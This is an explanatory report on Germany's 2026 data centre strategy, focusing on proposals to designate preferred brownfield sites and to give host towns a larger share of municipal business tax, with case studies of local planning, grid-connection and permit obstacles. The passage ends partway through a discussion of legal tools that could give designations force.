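# Land designation and municipal business tax in Germany's 2026 data centre strategy

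## What did the German government decide in March 2026?

On 18 March 2026, the German federal cabinet adopted the Data Centre Strategy (*Rechenzentrumsstrategie*), a policy paper on how the country can build more computing capacity. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had presented it to the press the day before. Most of its 28 measures concern electricity, technology and permits, but two concern data centre locations. One would have the government designate land as especially suitable for data centres. The other would give the towns that host data centres a larger share of the municipal business tax, which German municipalities levy on business profits.

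A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses servers and the power supply and cooling they need. The industry measures its size more by the electrical power its computing equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW), than by floor area. The *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), which the federal government sent to parliament, cites an estimate by the research institute Borderstep that German capacity totalled 2,980 MW in 2025. About 500 MW of that serves artificial intelligence and high-performance computing. About 2,000 facilities draw more than 100 kilowatts each, but the hundred or so that exceed 5 MW account for 48 percent of the capacity. More than half of the market is colocation, in which operators rent space, power and cooling to customers who run their own servers. Over a third of the national capacity is in and around Frankfurt, close to a large internet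 exchange and to the banks. Germany's data centres used roughly 21 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 4 percent of gross consumption.

### The announcement of 17 March

Wildberger, a physicist by training, ran Ceconomy, the retail group behind the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics shops, until May 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz then put him in charge of a new ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation, and he joined Merz's party, the Christian Democratic Union, the same year. He presented the strategy with the economy minister, Katherina Reiche. "We certainly have a lot of catching up to do," he said of Germany's position in the world, according to CGTN's *Germany sets fourfold AI capacity target for 2030* (2026).

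News agencies reported the two local measures in firm terms. Rinke and Burger (2026), writing for Reuters, listed "dedicating land for development" among the minister's proposals. They added that business tax would go to the town that attracts a new data centre, "no longer to where the company is headquartered". The Chinese agency Xinhua, drawing on the German agency dpa, likewise reported in a story carried by CGTN that Germany would levy the tax where the data centre stands rather than where the operating company has its registered office. Someone reading only these reports would have concluded that the whole tax was about to move.

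The minister's own description was more modest than the one-line agency summaries. In *Data centers*, a report from before the cabinet meeting by the German technology site heise online, Wildberger called it a goal of the strategy that the tax "is partly levied where the data center is located". A possible model was the split that already applies to wind turbines and large solar plants, where one part of the tax goes to the municipality with the installation and another to the operator's home municipality. The details were still open, and the digital ministry intended to work them out with the finance ministry, which has the main responsibility for tax. Because the heise report quotes Wildberger directly, it is a better guide than the agency summaries to what he was proposing, which was a share of the tax for the host town.

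### The targets

The government wants to at least double Germany's data centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, and to at least quadruple the part that serves AI and high-performance computing. Doubling the base of 2,980 MW gives a total of 5,960 MW, and quadrupling the AI share gives about 2,000 MW. In a speech to the Bundestag (the federal parliament) on 16 April, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zur Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, Wildberger (2026) rounded the total up to more than six gigawatts, to be reached in three and a half years.

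The federal government itself cites a forecast that helps show how ambitious these targets are. In 2025, before the strategy existed, Borderstep expected German capacity to reach 5,000 MW by 2030, with 40 percent of it, or about 2,000 MW, usable for AI and high-performance computing. The AI target is therefore no higher than what Borderstep already expected. The overall target is some 960 MW above the forecast, so the strategy would have to bring about roughly that much extra building. The forecast growth of 2,000 MW is not guaranteed, and it also needs sites and grid connections.

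The AI target also depends on which data centres count as AI capacity. The consultancy Deloitte put the capacity of data centres that could in principle run AI at 1.6 gigawatts in 2025, more than three times Borderstep's figure. Four times Deloitte's figure would be 6.4 gigawatts, more than the target for all German data centres. The government regards Borderstep's estimate as the most comprehensive available, and a "fourfold" increase makes sense only if measured from that estimate.

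The cabinet sorted the 28 measures into three fields of action. Ten fall under "energy and sustainability", where the government wants faster grid connections, workable rules for waste heat and lower electricity costs. Twelve fall under "technology and sovereignty", including support for at least one "AI gigafactory", a very large commercial AI data centre under a European programme. The remaining six, including the land and tax measures, fall under "site and land" (*Standort und Fläche*), which aims to make sites attractive to both investors and municipalities. The other four measures in this field are a list of criteria to help municipalities judge possible sites, the expansion of telecommunications networks, a review of permit procedures with operators, and an exchange of good practice between authorities.

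### What the cabinet committed itself to

On land, the cabinet agreed to "develop a concept" (*Konzept entwickeln*) for designating preferred areas (*Vorzugsflächen*). According to the strategy, experience from other countries suggests that it "could" make sense to identify certain areas as especially suitable, and "possibly" to market them, if certain preferential rules then apply there in return. The government intends to work this out with grid operators, the states, municipalities and business development agencies. It has brownfield land in mind, meaning land already used or built on, such as former power stations, mines and factories. Such sites usually have some infrastructure, and building on them spares open countryside. They should be ready for use, with no foreseeable competition for the same grid connection.

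The cabinet named no sites and set no target for their number or size. It did not say which authority would designate them or what the "preferential rules" would be, so in March 2026 developers could not tell whether a preferred area would bring a quicker permit, an earlier grid connection or only publicity.

The municipal business tax (*Gewerbesteuer*) is a tax on business profits that goes mainly to municipalities, each of which sets its own multiplier, a percentage that determines the local tax rate. If a company has establishments in several municipalities, the tax office divides the tax base among them (apportionment, or *Zerlegung*), usually in proportion to the wages paid in each place. According to the Bundestag's research service, a host town therefore shares in the operator's tax only to the extent that the data centre provides jobs, and data centres employ few people for their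 size.

The agencies' contrast between the host town and the headquarters was imprecise even as a description of existing law. The law allocates the tax by payroll rather than by registered office, and a data centre operator's payroll is often at an office elsewhere.

On municipal business tax, the cabinet said it would "examine" (*prüfen*) whether to introduce a special yardstick for data centres, so that host towns share "more strongly and more evenly" in the revenue and local acceptance rises. It pointed to the existing special rules for wind power, solar power and energy storage, but did not propose a formula or say what percentage should go to the host town. The passage refers to the "exclusive operation" of data centres, a restriction missing from the press reports. This wording seems to leave out companies that run a data centre alongside another business.

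A month later, in the Bundestag, Wildberger again used stronger wording than the cabinet had. He told members that the government "wants" to give municipalities with data centres a share of the business tax revenue. That is probably a fair statement of political intent, but it overstates the decision of 18 March, in which the government promised only to examine the idea and could still reject it.

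Neither wording altered anyone's rights, so no land changed its planning status on 18 March and no town gained a new claim to tax revenue. The government sent the strategy to parliament as a notification (*Unterrichtung*), not as a bill. Morgan Lewis' *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026), a briefing by an international law firm, describes it as a "non-binding policy framework".

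The federal government wants to start all the measures by March 2027 and to finish them by then "as far as possible and appropriate". The digital ministry is to monitor progress, and updated plans are to follow every year. Any measure that costs the federal budget extra money depends on the budget process. This condition matters less for the two local measures than for, say, research subsidies, because writing a concept costs little and a new apportionment rule mostly moves money between towns. The tax measure was originally only something to examine, but it has since become a clause in the draft *Einkommensteuerreformgesetz 2027* (the 2027 tax bill).

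### First reactions

The industry liked the targets but found the strategy vague. Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, called it an important signal but no great leap ("ein großer Wurf ist sie nicht") (Bitkom, 2026). He credited the government with being the first in Germany to have such a strategy, but objected that it too often stopped at general declarations of intent. He also doubted that the planned growth was enough. The United States had about 48 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2024, around sixteen times the German figure, and its ten largest data centres together had as much capacity as all 2,000 or so in Germany.

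As next steps, Wintergerst asked for relief on electricity costs, access to the grid, better regulation, and quicker planning and permits. His list included neither of the two local measures.

An alliance of data centre and network companies within eco, the association of the German internet industry, paid more attention to the towns. In eco's *Data Centre Strategy Remains Too Vague on Electricity Prices and Energy Efficiency* (2026), the alliance described local authorities as decisive for land, planning permission and public acceptance, and called a larger share of the tax for host towns "a sensible lever". It wrote as if the larger share were already planned, though the cabinet had promised only to examine it. Its main complaints were about electricity prices and energy efficiency. It found the adopted text on efficiency less concrete than a January draft, which had specified that new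 limits would apply to a data centre's efficiency as designed, not in daily operation. The March version promised only "more pragmatic" requirements.

Both bodies represent companies that would benefit from cheaper electricity, so they predictably put power prices first. Operators would also benefit from designated land, but the two bodies said relatively little about it, which suggests that they saw not much that was concrete on land in the March text.

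### Who decides where a data centre goes

The cabinet's wording is cautious for a legal reason as well as political ones. The federal government does not control most decisions about where data centres are built, and it has much more power over tax than over land.

Tax is the simpler case because a federal statute governs the business tax, including the yardstick the tax office uses to divide a company's tax base among municipalities. The Bundestag can change that yardstick nationwide with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Municipalities keep the right to set their multipliers but have no say over the apportionment.

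*Verfassungsrechtliche Grundlagen der Raumplanung* (Grotefels and Petschulat 2018) describes how the constitution divides power over land use between the federation and the states. The federation has written almost all of the law on local land-use planning, in the federal building code (*Baugesetzbuch*), and the states may not depart from it. There is also a federal statute on regional planning, which coordinates land use across municipal boundaries, but since a constitutional reform in 2006 each state may replace its provisions with rules of its own. The states also write the building regulations that deal with safety, and they generally carry out federal laws through their own authorities. The federal government's preferential rules would therefore apply in every state if they were put in the building code, but if they were put in the regional planning statute, any state could replace them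 with its own.

Municipalities decide how individual plots may be used, so a federal minister cannot simply zone a disused power station for a data centre. Article 28 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, guarantees municipalities the right to manage local affairs on their own responsibility, and the courts count planning among those affairs. A town exercises this right mainly through the local development plan (*Bebauungsplan*), which sets binding rules on what owners may build. Grotefels and Petschulat stress that the right exists within the laws, so the federation can narrow a town's choices by statute. A town's territory is also subject to regional plans and to plans for roads, railways and similar infrastructure. The federation has its own planning power for the country as a whole, but the Federal Administrative Court has held regional planning rules unlawful where they only regulated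 local land use.

The federal government acknowledges that the states and municipalities are "primarily responsible" for local site policy. Not all states are eager to direct where data centres are built. Hesse, which contains Frankfurt and has the most experience, has for now decided against including data centres in its state development plan, although some municipalities had suggested it. The *Leitfaden für Kommunen zur nachhaltigen Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren* (2025), a guide for local officials from the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation, explains that such a plan takes a long time to amend and needs complicated coordination, while the data centre business changes quickly.

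On the day of the cabinet decision, Wildberger (2026) assured members of parliament from the governing parties in a letter, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, that politicians would propose sites but private companies would make the final choice. Those companies look for electricity first. According to the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation, developers currently build data centres wherever they can get a grid connection contract, whether or not the site fits the town's plans.

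## What holds up a data centre at the local level?

Before building can start, a large data centre needs a site, a grid connection, a local development plan that allows it, a building permit and, in most cases, an emissions permit for its emergency generators. The American operator Vantage wanted to build five halls with a capacity of 174 MW in Groß-Gerau, a town south-west of Frankfurt, according to Structure Research's *New Vantage Data Centers campus in Frankfurt, Germany in jeopardy*. That is nearly 6 percent of the capacity of all German data centres in 2025. The project never reached the permit stage, because the town council turned it down in February 2026.

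Operators often blame delays on official procedures. The German Datacenter Association is a trade body for around 260 companies. Its autumn 2025 submission to the digital ministry, *Positionen der GDA für eine nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, describes long and inconsistent procedures as a central obstacle to investment. The association attributes the problem to how the federal building code, the states' building regulations and federal emissions law interact. The table shows the whole process, including the steps that these three sets of rules do not cover.

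| Step | Main legal basis | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Purchase or lease contract | Landowner | Open |
| Grid connection | Energy Industry Act (*Energiewirtschaftsgesetz*) | Grid operator | Depends on free capacity; can mean waiting years for a new substation |
| Local development plan | Federal building code | Town council | No claim to a finishing date; the draft is open to comment for at least 30 days |
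| Building permit | State building regulations and federal building code | Building authority of the district or larger city | Deadlines differ between states |
| Emissions permit for generators | Federal Immission Control Act (*Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*) | State or district authority | Seven months from a complete application, with a possible extension of three; often over a year in practice, according to the German Datacenter Association |

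Developers usually work on several steps at once, since a site and a connection each have little or no value without the other.

### A site in the right place

Vantage already had its land, as the investors had bought the 14-hectare site on the edge of Groß-Gerau before the council voted, according to a report carried by Grabien. The town planning office's assessment for councillors, *Ansiedlung Rechenzentrum* (Kreisstadt Groß-Gerau, 2025), describes the site as formerly sealed over completely and in need of soil remediation. It was therefore a brownfield, the kind of land the federal government has in mind for its preferred areas.

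Data centres do not need much land in total. Vantage planned about 12 MW per hectare. At Wenzenbach, near Regensburg in Bavaria, the Spanish developer Ignis Energy wants to fit 300 MW on about ten hectares, according to *Wenzenbacher protestieren mit Traktor und Pferden gegen XXL-Rechenzentrum* (2026), a report by the regional news site idowa. At those densities, doubling Germany's capacity would take about 100 to 240 hectares nationwide. This estimate rests on only two projects and leaves out new substations and power lines, but it suggests that the shortage is of land in the right places.

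Libbe (2026), a researcher at the German Institute of Urban Affairs, says operators look for a link to an internet exchange, an established digital economy nearby, and strong power lines that rarely fail. Existing data centres also attract new ones, because demand for capacity grows where many data and data services are already concentrated, and operators expand there instead of building elsewhere. Libbe therefore expects today's hubs to remain the centres of growth.

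The property consultancy JLL counted 745 MW of data centre capacity in operation around Frankfurt, 542 MW under construction and 383 MW planned, so more capacity was on the way than in use. These figures appear in *Rechenzentren, Cloud & Edge* (2026), a position paper by the Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the Christian Democrats. JLL's 745 MW is only a quarter of the national total, while the federal government, citing Borderstep, puts the region's share at "more than a third", probably because the two count different kinds of data centre. The government acknowledges in its strategy that the region, like London and Amsterdam, is increasingly running up against the limits of both land and grid.

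Few operators have built data centres in the places with the most room. About 20 percent of German data centres are in rural areas, but only 1.4 percent are in very rural areas with a weak economy. These shares count every data centre equally, and the medium-sized and large ones cluster in prosperous cities, so the weak rural areas probably have an even smaller share of total capacity. The government considers rural areas suitable, partly because they produce much of the country's renewable power. It also sees growing interest in Berlin and Brandenburg and in the Rhineland's lignite district, where the grid is favourable.

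In popular locations, other firms want the same land. Infrastructure funds and private equity investors have also begun to secure plots and power early for possible data centres. Frankfurt's city government responded with a data centre concept, part of its plan for commercial land, that marks some areas as suitable and rules out others. The concept worried operators from the start. Stadtverordnetenversammlung Wiesbaden's *Rechenzentrum* (2022) records a motion dealt with by the neighbouring city's council in May 2022, which cited press reports that Frankfurt had only 75 hectares left for growth. At the density Vantage planned, 75 hectares would hold around 930 MW, more than JLL later counted in operation in the entire region, so even that area left considerable room for growth, provided there was power for it.

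### The grid connection

A developer applies for a grid connection to the company that runs the regional distribution grid or, for the very largest projects, to one of the four transmission system operators, which run the extra-high-voltage network. The town has no part in the decision. Under the Energy Industry Act, grid operators must connect customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They may refuse if they can show that a connection is impossible or unreasonable for operational, technical or economic reasons, which can include a lack of capacity.

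Demand for grid connections far exceeds what the grid can offer. Data centres compete for them with factories switching from gas to electricity, operators of large heat pumps and, above all at present, developers of large batteries, which store cheap power for sale when prices rise. By autumn 2025, battery developers had asked the four transmission operators for 204 gigawatts of connections, according to the German Datacenter Association, while batteries with about 1.6 gigawatts were in operation. All of Germany's data centres together come to about three gigawatts.

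Most of the 204 gigawatts will probably never be built, but the requests still obstructed other applicants. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a 2007 ordinance on connecting power stations also applied to large batteries, which gave battery developers priority. The government amended the ordinance at the end of 2025 to stop battery projects from blocking connections. It has also promised to propose a new allocation procedure that would let transmission operators reserve capacity for data centres.

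Pressure on the grid will grow. The Bundesregierung's *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question from July, cites a forecast that data centres will use 31 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 and 80 in 2045, up from about 21 in 2025. A draft of the national grid plan allows for 78 to 116 terawatt-hours in its scenarios for 2037 and 2045, based on what large consumers have announced.

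Ignis ran into this shortage of grid connections at Wenzenbach, where its planned data centre would be the largest in Germany and cost more than two billion euros. In September, Seyfferth (2026) pointed out in *Rechenzentrum Wenzenbach* that the project depended first of all on the transmission operator TenneT. TenneT intends to build a substation between Wenzenbach and the neighbouring municipality of Zeitlarn by 2032, which would provide capacity for projects that use a lot of power. On 4 December Ignis confirmed that TenneT was not offering it a connection there for the time being, according to idowa's *Rückschlag für Mega-Projekt* (2026). The Berlin battery company Terra-One said that it had received an offer for its planned storage park in Zeitlarn.

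TenneT confirmed only that it had made offers, not how many or to whom, so its reasons for passing over the data centre are unknown. A battery developer could still be chosen over a data centre a year after the government had changed the ordinance. Even an offer to the data centre would not have helped meet the federal target for 2030, because the substation is not due to open until 2032.

Since 2025 the law has provided a framework for flexible connection agreements, in which the customer accepts a limit on its supply, either permanently or at certain times. A data centre can then open with part of its load and add more as the grid expands. These agreements help where a substation has spare capacity, but not where TenneT has yet to build the substation.

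### The local development plan

Some projects can go ahead without a new or amended local development plan. If an existing plan already permits a building of the intended type and size, the developer can apply for a building permit straight away. The developer can also do this where there is no plan, as long as the site is in a built-up area and the building fits in with its surroundings. A campus of several large halls often meets neither condition, so the town has to draw up a new plan or amend the old one.

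The council first formally resolves to prepare a plan. The town then consults residents and the relevant authorities, such as those for water and nature conservation, in two rounds. For the second round, it publishes a full draft, normally with an environmental report, and takes comments for at least 30 days. If the town makes substantial changes to the draft after receiving comments, it has to consult again. The council must weigh the public and private interests against one another before it adopts the plan as a by-law.

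The *Stellungnahme der Verwaltung* from Stadt Raunheim, a town near Frankfurt airport, notes that regional plans limit what the council can choose. A town that wants a data centre on land the regional plan reserves for something else needs the regional planners' agreement first.

Local politics counts most when the council decides whether to draw up a local development plan, which it is entirely free not to do. The building code gives nobody a legal right to a plan and does not let a town create that right by contract. A developer who has paid for the land therefore cannot sue to make the council plan there, or to make it do so by a certain date.

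Groß-Gerau's council used that freedom very early. The planning office had advised settling the important terms with Vantage by contract before the council formally opened the planning process, above all how much waste heat the operator would supply, at what temperature, and what it would contribute to the cost of using it. In February 2026 the councillors voted against even starting contract negotiations (Oladimeji, 2026, *Vantage Refused Approval For Data Center Project Outside Frankfurt*). The vote was 18 to 14, according to a report carried by Grabien that cites the newspaper *Welt*. The Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the Left and the business-friendly Free Democrats were among those opposed, while the Christian Democrats (CDU) were in favour, so the split did not simply follow left-right lines.

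SPD group leader Susanne Theisen-Canibol argued that others would earn very large sums from the data centre while the tax revenue "would not remain in Groß-Gerau". Opponents also objected that the five buildings were too big and would dominate the townscape. The Greens warned that the buildings would block a corridor that brings fresh air into the town and would heat the area like "93,000 ovens or 23,000 saunas", as Brussels Signal (2026) reported.

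The arithmetic behind the comparison with ovens is correct. The 174 MW works out at about 1.9 kilowatts per oven and 7.6 per sauna, which are ordinary values, and practically all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. How much warmer this would make the town depends on the wind, the cooling system and how much of the heat a district heating network takes away.

Thomas Hlubek, leader of the CDU group, called the decision "disastrous" and said the town was missing out on "millions in tax revenue". The planning office's estimate fell between the parties' positions. It expected low to moderate receipts from municipal business tax, which would take at least about ten years to reach the forecast level, and advised against relying on them in the budget. Property tax would provide reliable revenue immediately, but much less of it. Hlubek may well have been right about long-term revenue,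 but not about the budgets the sitting councillors would have to pass.

### The building permit and the emissions permit

If the council had given its approval, Vantage would have moved on to the permits, where its legal position would have been much stronger. The authorities must grant a permit if the project complies with all the rules they have to check. They can impose conditions, but they cannot turn a project down because the town has changed its mind about data centres.

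The building authority checks, among other things, structural safety, fire protection and compliance with the local development plan. The district usually does this for small towns, while larger cities have their own authority. Big halls generally count as "special buildings" (*Sonderbauten*), which officials examine more thoroughly. The German Datacenter Association wants fixed deadlines for decisions on these buildings. It also wants applications to count as complete after a certain time, which suggests that its members lose time over requests for further documents.

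Data centres need the emissions permit because of the diesel generators that take over if the grid fails. A large campus has dozens of them. Under an ordinance to the Immission Control Act, plants that can burn fuel with a heat output of 50 MW or more must get a permit through a formal procedure in which the public can object. A diesel generator turns roughly 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so the threshold corresponds to about 20 MW of electrical output. To back up 174 MW of computing, Vantage would have needed generators with a heat output of well over 400 MW.

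By law the authority has seven months to decide and may extend this by three. The German Datacenter Association says the procedures often last more than a year. This is possible because the statutory period begins only when the application is complete. The association blames the air quality rules, which it says take little account of generators that run only for tests and in emergencies. As a result, authorities read the rules differently, and some require taller chimneys or stricter limits on running hours than the association thinks necessary.

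"Often over a year" is an interested party's estimate and is not based on a set of cases. It is the only duration given for Germany in the association's chapter on planning and permits. The association also wants faster local development plans but does not say how long they take now.

### Why a town may say no

The planning office in Groß-Gerau wrote its assessment before the vote and included the project's advantages. Under each heading, it gave up to five points for strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and risks. The assessment is therefore a better guide to a town's reasoning than either side's slogans.

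The office expected a data centre to create fewer permanent jobs than ordinary businesses would on the same area, and only some of those jobs would be skilled. This is the main objection to using commercial land for data centres. A town with one large free plot can give it to a single operator with a small staff or divide it among several firms that employ more people. Those firms may also pay the town more, because business tax is divided among a firm's locations according to wages. Construction companies and suppliers would have gained, mostly while the work lasted.

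The office gave the project no points for strengths and four for weaknesses on climate. Large buildings would hold back the cool air that flows into the town at night, and the servers would add heat. The office gave the same scores for critical infrastructure. It regarded the data centre as a possible target for terrorism, cyberattacks and sabotage, and expected extra costs for local disaster protection that it could not quantify. This worry rarely comes up in the national debate, where politicians tend to say that data centres improve security.

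Waste heat received the full five points for opportunities, the only such score among the headings on business and the environment, but also four each for weaknesses and risks. The servers could in principle have warmed much of the town, but Kreisstadt Groß-Gerau would have needed a costly network with pipes about 60 centimetres wide, which would have competed for space with the lines already under the streets. Households could have declined to connect, and no company had yet agreed to distribute the heat.

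The planners were less worried about noise, exhaust fumes and lighting. They gave two points for risks and thought that contracts requiring cleaner generators and sound insulation could reduce the nuisance. They were also concerned that lowering the groundwater level might affect nearby homes and a railway line. A data centre's water consumption depends mainly on its cooling system, so a general fear of water shortage may not apply to a given project.

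The office also gave scores of four for strengths to soil clean-up, to nature conservation, because the project offered a chance to restore a stream, and to traffic, which would have been light after construction. The brownfield site clearly helped the project in the assessment, but not enough to win the vote.

At Wenzenbach the complaint about land was different. The site is at Abbachhof, in what idowa's *Geplantes Rechenzentrum bei Wenzenbach* calls a natural idyll, and opponents named their group the citizens' initiative for nature conservation against the data centre. On 13 November 2026 more than 200 people (about 300 by a later count) marched, some with tractors and horses, to the school where Ignis was to present its plans that evening. They feared for the countryside and worried about noise, heat and water use. The mayor had earlier rejected the opponents' accusations, according to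 idowa's *Streit um das geplante Rechenzentrum in Wenzenbach*. By November he shared their concern but thought the direction had already been decided. Three weeks later TenneT's decision became known, and the project was off for the moment.

Data centre plans can also be contentious at former industrial sites. At Neckarwestheim in Baden-Württemberg, the site of a closed nuclear power station, the energy company EnBW spent three and a half hours in September 2026 explaining its local projects, including a data centre. *Geplantes Rechenzentrum der EnBW in Neckarwestheim bewegt weiter die Gemüter* (Bubenheimer, 2026) reported that the plan continued to stir emotions in the area.

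Other towns have supported data centres. Gießen, north of Frankfurt, cleared the way for its first in August 2026, according to ntv's *Erstes Rechenzentrum Gießens darf gebaut werden* (2026). It is to be built on six hectares in the west of the city together with a new commercial area, which may have softened the objection that a data centre keeps other firms out. In Raunheim, near Groß-Gerau, the council unanimously adopted an energy plan in June 2022 that set aside sites for data centres because it wanted their waste heat for homes and businesses. Opponents in Groß-Gerau objected to such heat, comparing it to that of thousands of ovens.

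### Delay or local control?

Business groups want to limit local discretion. The German Datacenter Association proposes a single federal guide to permits, common standards for all the states, and fast-track local development plans with shorter consultation rounds. It argues that harmonised rules would limit the differences in how authorities use their discretion. The Wirtschaftsrat warns that unclear or lengthy permit procedures can put investors off. The federal government partly agrees. It lists among Germany's weaknesses that procedures are often not designed for large campuses and that municipalities heavily influence them, but it presents the claim that they take too long only as the industry's view.

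Libbe argues from the municipal perspective that a data centre, once built, mainly affects the town around it, whatever its national importance. A town should therefore ask how much of the value created will stay there, what it wants to require on location and waste heat, and whether the project fits its plans for climate and commercial land. Libbe does not consider such demands a hindrance, because residents will not accept data centres without them. Libbe prefers a strategy for the whole town, like Frankfurt's, to deciding each application separately, but concedes that people disagree about how tightly a town should steer development.

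The two camps are partly talking about different steps. The association's one figure for delay concerns the emissions permit, which a town council does not issue. The longest wait in these cases, until 2032, is for a substation. In Groß-Gerau, the council said no before the procedure had begun, so a shorter consultation period would have made no difference. The municipalities' argument is also incomplete. Local control may be necessary for acceptance, as Libbe says, but it also lets 18 councillors reject a project of national scale for purely local reasons.

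Public data do not show how often each obstacle stops a project. The federal government told parliament in July 2026 that it had no complete list of the data centres planned or under construction, because most are private investments. Some companies have given it details in confidence, which it will not publish. It plans to measure progress towards its capacity targets only at the end of the current parliamentary term. Until then, the debate will rest on individual cases, and newspapers are more likely to report disputed projects than those a council readily approves.

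A town that wants a data centre can do much to remove local obstacles. It can offer land it owns, start the local development plan before an investor is in a hurry, and settle waste heat, noise and the look of the buildings by contract. If it is large enough to have its own building authority, it can also give that authority enough staff. It can ask the regional planners to change their plan and the state to issue an emissions permit promptly, but those decisions are theirs. It has the least control over the grid. It can tell the grid operator early what it is planning, but it cannot require a substation to be built or move a project up the connection queue.

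## How would designated land help a project find a site and a permit?

A developer has to find a plot, a power supply and a willing council separately, and may buy the land before knowing whether power and the council's support will be available. The federal government wants public bodies to do part of this search in advance by designating preferred areas. In its March strategy, the government expects that identifying land early will make site selection faster, keep investors away from unsuitable places and raise environmental questions sooner.

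The cabinet named partners for the concept but has not divided the work among them, though each has something the others lack. Grid operators know which substations have spare capacity, states can change regional plans, and municipalities sometimes own suitable land. Development agencies are in touch with investors and could market the finished sites to them.

An investor who chose a preferred area would benefit from favourable rules, but the government has not said what those rules would be. A quicker permit would depend on state and district authorities, an earlier grid connection would depend on the grid operator, and a finished local development plan would depend on the town. The federal government cannot provide any of these by itself, but it can propose changes to the laws that the other bodies apply.

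A few dozen well-chosen sites would be plenty for the programme, because doubling Germany's data centre capacity would take about seventeen campuses of the size Vantage planned in Groß-Gerau.

Industry supports designating land, with reservations. In a consultation response published by the German government, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked states and municipalities to designate suitable land close to power and water and to adapt their land-use plans. It did not want regulation to push data centres into particular regions. The association eco called preferred areas one possible solution, but also wanted quicker procedures everywhere. An operator with a site outside the preferred areas would gain nothing from them, and could wait longer for a permit if authorities dealt with the designated sites first.

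### Why brownfields?

Brownfields are attractive because building on them spares open land and somebody has already paid for part of the servicing (*Erschließung*), such as roads, water pipes, sewers and power lines.

Former power station sites are especially attractive because they already have high-capacity power lines, but those lines were built to carry electricity away. Whether the grid can deliver as much power to the site depends on the network behind the lines and on how much capacity the grid operator has since promised to other customers. Battery developers also have good reason to want these sites. The government is looking for brownfields where it expects no such competition, which may rule out some of the best-connected ones.

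The land itself can also cause problems. Hog and Frieser (2026), in *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, a briefing from the law firm Görg, advise investors to check for contamination, other people's rights to use the land and restrictions that protect historic buildings. Under German soil protection law, the authorities can make the current owner pay for a clean-up, not only the original polluter, so a developer who buys an old industrial site may become liable for its contamination. A utility may have the right to run a pipe across the part of the plot where the developer wants to build a hall. An old turbine hall may be a listed building that the developer has to keep.

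These risks make it harder to provide the "ready to use" sites the government wants. A brownfield is ready only once somebody has examined the soil, dealt with other people's rights and, if necessary, demolished the old buildings. The strategy does not say who should do this work or pay for it. Designation would save investors significant time if the state or the town did the work first. Otherwise, investors would mainly use it to decide where to start their own investigations.

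Waste heat rules narrow the choice of sites further. Bitkom (2025) pointed out that the Energy Efficiency Act steers data centres towards large heating networks, which are in conurbations, where grid capacity is often short. An old power station in the countryside may have strong power lines but few homes nearby to heat. The government acknowledges this conflict. According to Hog and Frieser, its draft amendment of June 2026 still requires new data centres to reuse at least 10 percent of their energy, rising to 20 percent from 2028, but exempts some, including those without a suitable heating network nearby. The exemption would make remote brownfields more viable, but the nearest town would get no heat, one of the few direct benefits a data centre can offer its neighbours.

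### What could give a designation legal force?

A list of preferred areas would not be binding on its own. If the federal government had put the Groß-Gerau site on such a list in January 2026, the council could still have voted as it did in February. According to *The Federal Government's Data Centre Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Luther, towns are in principle free to decide whether to designate land for data centres.

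To change that, somebody would have to use one of the tools of German planning law, which work at different levels.

#### Priority areas in regional plans

A state or regional planning authority can reserve land for a particular use by marking it as a priority area (*Vorranggebiet*). Public authorities may not plan anything there that is incompatible with that use, and towns must adapt their own plans accordingly. A weaker designation, the reservation area (*Vorbehaltsgebiet*), gives the use extra weight when planners balance competing interests but lets them decide against it. Priority areas are easily confused with the federal idea of preferred areas, which Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*, another law firm's briefing, calls "priority areas".

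A priority area at Groß-Gerau would have stopped the council from zoning the land for housing, but it would not alone have given Vantage permission to build. The council could have left the site empty, unless the state had taken the unusual step of ordering it to draw up a plan. Priority areas are therefore better at keeping a site free for a data centre than at getting one built. They also take time, which is one reason Hesse has not included data centres in its state development plan.

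#### Special zones in local development plans

A town can designate a special zone (*Sondergebiet*) for data centres in a local development plan and specify the height and position of the halls and the noise limits. This is the most useful designation for a developer because a project that complies with the plan can go straight to the permit stage, but towns do not have to create such a zone.

The town can adopt such a plan before it has an investor, or draw it up for one project. For a project-specific plan, the developer works out the project with the town and commits to building it by an agreed date. Bitkom (2026) calls for a fast-track procedure for these plans, with clear deadlines and the option of starting the other permit procedures while the plan is being drawn up. That could save months for a project the council supports, but it would not make an unwilling council start a plan.

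#### Privileged building in the countryside

The federal building code generally bars new construction in the "outer area" (*Außenbereich*), roughly the land that lies outside built-up areas and has no full local development plan. Section 35 lists the exceptions, such as farm buildings and wind turbines. These "privileged" projects can get a permit without a local development plan, unless a conflicting public interest prevents it.

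eco wants data centres on the list. It argues that they serve society as a whole, like other privileged infrastructure, and often have to be close to strong power lines on large plots that are hard to find inside towns. The American operator CyrusOne registered the same request with the Bundestag's lobby register on 10 June 2026, in CyrusOne's *Beschleunigung der Genehmigung von Rechenzentren im Städtebaurecht* (2026). Bitkom asks for less. It would privilege only data centres that matter beyond the local area or are closely tied to a location by energy and grid infrastructure, and only under clear conditions.

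Of these tools, privileged status would take the most power away from councils. The building authority would still need the town's consent, but the town could withhold it only for reasons in planning law, not out of a general dislike of data centres, and the state could override an unlawful refusal. Privileged status would also work against the government's preference for brownfields, since it would make open fields near a substation easier to build on. After the protests at Wenzenbach, it seems unlikely to make data centres more popular.

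#### Overriding public interest

Bitkom's *Rechenzentren schneller bauen. Digitale Souveränität stärken* (August 2026) proposes a different approach, a clause in the Telecommunications Act stating that the construction of certain data centres is in the "overriding public interest" until the end of 2030. Telecommunications networks already have this status. The clause would cover only data centres that count as critical infrastructure, from 3.5 MW upwards, together with their grid connections and emergency power.

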